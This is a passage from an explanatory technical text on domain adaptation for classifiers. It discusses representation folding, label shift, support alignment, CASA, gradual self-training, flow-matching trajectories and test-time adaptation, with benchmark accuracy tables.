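In the example with inputs up to 1.25, a representation could fold the line back at 1, so that 1.1 becomes 0.9 and 1.25 becomes 0.75. Every test input then has a feature value between 0 and 1, where training examples are plentiful. But the feature value 0.9, which comes only from the input 0.9 in training, comes equally often from 0.9 and 1.1 in use. If the correct label is A for 0.9 and B for 1.1, the probability of A given the feature value 0.9 is 100% in training and 50% in use. The label probabilities given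 the features therefore differ between training and use, even though the label probabilities given the input are the same.

Johansson and colleagues prove a bound with a separate term for this effect. With the 0–1 loss, it is

test error ≤ weighted training error + support term + η.

The support term adds up how far the test density exceeds the training density wherever the training density is below a chosen threshold. The last term, η, is the extra error at deployment caused by information the representation discarded. Suppose the classifier's training error is 2%, spread evenly.

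| Term | Original inputs | Folded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted training error | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Support term | 20% | 0% |
| η | 0% | up to 19.6% |

The worst case is 21.6% in both columns. Folding removed the gap from the features, but it moved the uncertainty from a term developers can estimate to one they cannot. A constant representation, which gives all inputs the same features, would make the overlap complete and the features useless. So overlap in the features is not evidence that the inputs overlap.

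Discarding colour was harmless for the coloured digits, and the results on MNIST-M suggest that backgrounds can be discarded too. Johansson and colleagues propose keeping representations close to invertible by training them to reconstruct the input. This may limit the loss of useful information, but it makes the overlap that the method needs harder to achieve.

### When class frequencies differ

Matching the feature distributions of the training and test data can cause errors even if no classes are swapped. Suppose the training data are half A and half B, but 90% of test inputs are A. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, any classifier that uses them predicts B equally often in both. A classifier with no training errors therefore predicts B for half of the test inputs. Only 10% of test inputs are B, so the classifier mislabels at least 40% of the test set.

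Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

training error + test error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)².

The formula holds when d_labels is at least d_features. Each d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, d_features is 0 and the limit is about 7%, much weaker than the 40% from direct counting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ, and proposes reweighting the classes before matching.

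Experiments show the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to pairs of digit collections with different class frequencies, test accuracy rose quickly and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the test set but kept all of them in training, which leaves no gap in the training data. Ordinary training should do well in this case, yet domain-adversarial training got steadily worse as they removed more digits. When they refitted only the final classifier with test labels, accuracy was almost as good as with full training on those labels. The features still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the original classifier attached the wrong labels to them.

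### Matching supports instead of distributions

A classifier needs the test features to fall where training features exist, but it does not need them to fall there equally often. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, therefore match only the supports. Their measure of mismatch between two feature distributions P and Q is

D(P, Q) = E_P[distance from z to the support of Q] + E_Q[distance from z to the support of P].

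If the As and Bs each occupy the same region in both sets, D is zero whether As make up 50% or 90% of the test set.

Measuring distances to a support is hard with many features, so Tong and colleagues use the discriminator's output, a single number. An ideal discriminator returns log P(z) − log Q(z), which is infinite only where one density is zero. They prove that, if both densities stay between fixed positive limits on their supports, the supports of the outputs match exactly when the supports of the features do. The extractor and the classifier then minimise

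label loss on training examples + λ × D(outputs for training inputs, outputs for test inputs),

while the discriminator learns to separate the sets as before. D is easy to compute here, because it only requires each output's nearest neighbour in the other set. A small batch may contain no examples of a rare class, which would make its support look too small. The method therefore also compares each batch with up to 1,000 earlier outputs from each set.

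Tong and colleagues trained on one collection of handwritten digits (USPS), with all ten digits equally common, and tested on another (MNIST), in which they made some digits more common than others. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten digits, as the median of five runs.

| Share of the most common digit in the test data | 10% | 34% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 72.9% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
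| Domain-adversarial training | 97.8% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 57.8% |
| Support alignment | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 90.4% |

In the most unequal case, domain-adversarial training correctly classified only 0.9% of examples of its worst digit, compared with 68.4% for support alignment. Reweighting the classes before matching distributions gave an average accuracy of 74.4%.

The weaker aim lowers accuracy when class frequencies are equal. On VisDA-2017, where models learn from computer-generated images and are tested on photographs, support alignment reached 64.8% accuracy with equal frequencies, compared with 75.4% for domain-adversarial training. With the most unequal frequencies, support alignment did better, at 52.5% compared with 43.1%.

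### Matching supports class by class

Matching the overall supports does not prevent swapped classes, because sofas and benches occur in both sets of images. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Support Alignment for Domain Adaptation with Label Shift*, compare the supports separately for each class. For a class y, let P_y and Q_y be the distributions of its features in training and in use. The measure becomes

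D_c = Σ_y { p(y) E_{P_y}[distance to the support of Q_y] + q(y) E_{Q_y}[distance to the support of P_y] }.

Calculating D_c requires test labels, so their method, CASA, uses the classifier's own predictions instead. The discriminator receives the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities, and the network minimises

label loss + λ₁ × support mismatch + λ₂ × entropy of test predictions + λ₃ × sensitivity to small input changes.

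The entropy term makes predictions on test inputs more confident, and the last term keeps them stable when the input changes slightly.

The table shows accuracy averaged over classes. For the unequal case, Nguyen and colleagues drew the class frequencies in the test data at random. With ten classes, each class's share averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

| Task | Test frequencies | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Support alignment | CASA |
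|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (USPS to MNIST) | Equal | 73.9% | 97.8% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| | Unequal | 73.8% | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Object photographs (STL to CIFAR) | Equal | 69.9% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| | Unequal | 67.9% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Generated images to photographs (VisDA-2017) | Equal | 55.6% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| | Unequal | 55.1% | 56.4% | 60.1% | 63.2% |

CASA largely avoids support alignment's loss of accuracy when class frequencies are equal, and it does better than both older methods when they are unequal. Matching by class accounts for only part of this improvement. On the digits, averaged over all levels of imbalance, support alignment reached 91.5%, CASA with the support term alone reached 92.4%, and CASA with the other two terms added reached 95.6%.

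CASA would not correct the cats and dogs either. If the classifier has learned "sofa means cat", the inputs it predicts to be cats have the same features in both sets, so the mismatch measured with predicted labels is zero. But D_c for the true labels is not zero, because the true classes have no features in common across the two sets. This contradicts the statement by Nguyen and colleagues that the first is zero exactly when the second is. Their statement does hold if D_c also uses predicted labels. The benchmarks would not reveal CASA's weakness, because a digit or an object looks broadly similar in both collections.

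### Self-training

Self-training treats a classifier's predictions on unlabelled inputs, called pseudo-labels, as correct and trains a new classifier on them, sometimes repeatedly. This works if most of the pseudo-labels are right and the new inputs form clear groups, because the new classifier's decision boundary can then fall between the groups.

Suppose inputs of class A all lie close to 0 on a line and those of class B close to 1, so the classifier puts its boundary at 0.5. If both groups move up by 0.3, every pseudo-label is still right, and self-training can move the boundary to 0.8. If both groups instead move up by 1.2 in one step, every input lies above 0.5 and is labelled B, so self-training produces a classifier that predicts B everywhere.

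### Adapting in small steps

Unlabelled data from between the two settings can split one large shift into several small ones. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses gradual self-training, which uses a sequence of unlabelled datasets. At each step, the current classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the next dataset, and a new classifier is trained on them. In the example, four steps of 0.3 cover the distance of 1.2 with no wrong pseudo-labels, although the original and final inputs do not overlap.

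The guarantee by Kumar and colleagues covers linear classifiers with a margin, the distance they try to keep between the boundary and the data. It assumes that:

- at every step, some linear classifier separates most of the data with this margin;
- within each class, the inputs move by at most a distance ρ per step, and ρ is smaller than the margin;
- the class frequencies stay the same.

The limit on movement rules out swapped classes, because the classes would have to cross the boundary to swap. The correct classifier can still change from step to step, so the labelling rule need not stay fixed.

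Errors can still build up. Apart from sampling error and the error of the best possible classifier, each step multiplies the upper bound on the loss by 2/(1 − ρ/margin). If ρ is half the margin, the factor is 4, and the bound for the whole sequence allows a loss of 0.1% to grow to 25.6% after three steps. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case where the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the classes are perfectly separable and data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero.

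One test of the method used American high-school portraits. A classifier learned to identify students' gender from 2,000 labelled photographs taken from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised the 75% to 77%, while self-training in date order on 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between raised it to 84%.

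Regularisation, which limits the size of the weights, was essential. Without it, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotated digits. A classifier's predictions already match its own pseudo-labels, so it can lower the loss by enlarging its weights without changing any prediction. When the weights are limited, it has to move the boundary to lower the loss.

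The inputs in the intermediate data must also change gradually from the original ones to the final ones. Kumar and colleagues tried mixing a growing share of final images into the original ones, and gradual self-training did not help. Each added image was still as far from the training data as before. Slowly increasing the share of unfamiliar inputs is therefore not enough to handle a support shift.

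### Missing or artificial intermediate data

Recent methods still assume small steps. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) states this explicitly, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that pseudo-labels can deteriorate badly with too few intermediate datasets. According to *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), suitable unlabelled data are often unavailable in practice. Its method creates intermediate images by editing patches of the training images.

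Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace separate jumps with continuous paths. Their method, FlowGDA, trains a network to predict a velocity at each point in feature space, and these velocities move features from one dataset towards the next. If z_l and z_r are features from neighbouring datasets, the network learns to predict the displacement z_r − z_l at points along the straight line between them. To help features keep their class as they move, FlowGDA moves the labelled training features along the learned paths and penalises the network if the original classifier no longer labels them correctly.

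| Test | Domain-adversarial | Gradual self-training | FlowGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 44.2% | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| Digits with shifting colours | 56.5% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Portraits | 73.8% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

Both gradual methods far outperform domain-adversarial training, which suggests that having intermediate data matters more than how a method uses them. All three benchmarks provide an ordered sequence of datasets, but no such sequence is available for many real gaps between the training data and the new setting.

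When few intermediate datasets exist, developers can generate more. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes methods that do this with generative models or along an optimal-transport path, which pairs old and new inputs so that the total distance moved is as small as possible. Minimizing distance may not produce the correct pairing. A cat on a sofa can become a cat on a bench by changing the furniture, or a dog on a sofa by changing the animal. If both changes count as equally large, the method may choose either pairing, and a smooth path can carry the label "cat" to a dog. Observed intermediate data can show which pairing is correct because they record a change that actually happened, whereas generated data depend on the chosen measure of distance.

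### Adapting while the classifier is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on the inputs it receives in use, often with pseudo-labels. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) explains that errors accumulate because uncertain predictions, which are the most likely to be wrong, also have the largest influence on training. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the difference between the logits has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the pseudo-label. A prediction with 55% confidence therefore produces a gradient 45 times as large as one with 99% confidence does.

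Ignoring predictions below a confidence threshold reduces this problem, although a fixed threshold may not suit a sequence of different conditions. A threshold also offers little protection outside the training support, where the classifier can be confident and wrong. If a classifier that learned odd and even from the digits 0 to 3 confidently labels every 4 "odd", the 4s pass the threshold, and each update reinforces the mistake. Its predictions become more confident and consistent, which could easily look like successful adaptation.

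Adaptation without labels works better when the inputs leave the training support slowly, because each update is a step of gradual self-training. Suppose the boundary starts at 0.5, and the groups at 0 (class A) and 1 drift upwards by 0.1 a day. Updating every three days keeps all the pseudo-labels correct. After six days without an update, class A has reached 0.6 and crossed the boundary, so the next update would train on wrong labels for all of class A. A new hospital or type of camera usually changes the inputs abruptly, with no intermediate inputs to learn from. In that case, a few labels from the new setting are much safer than adaptation without labels.
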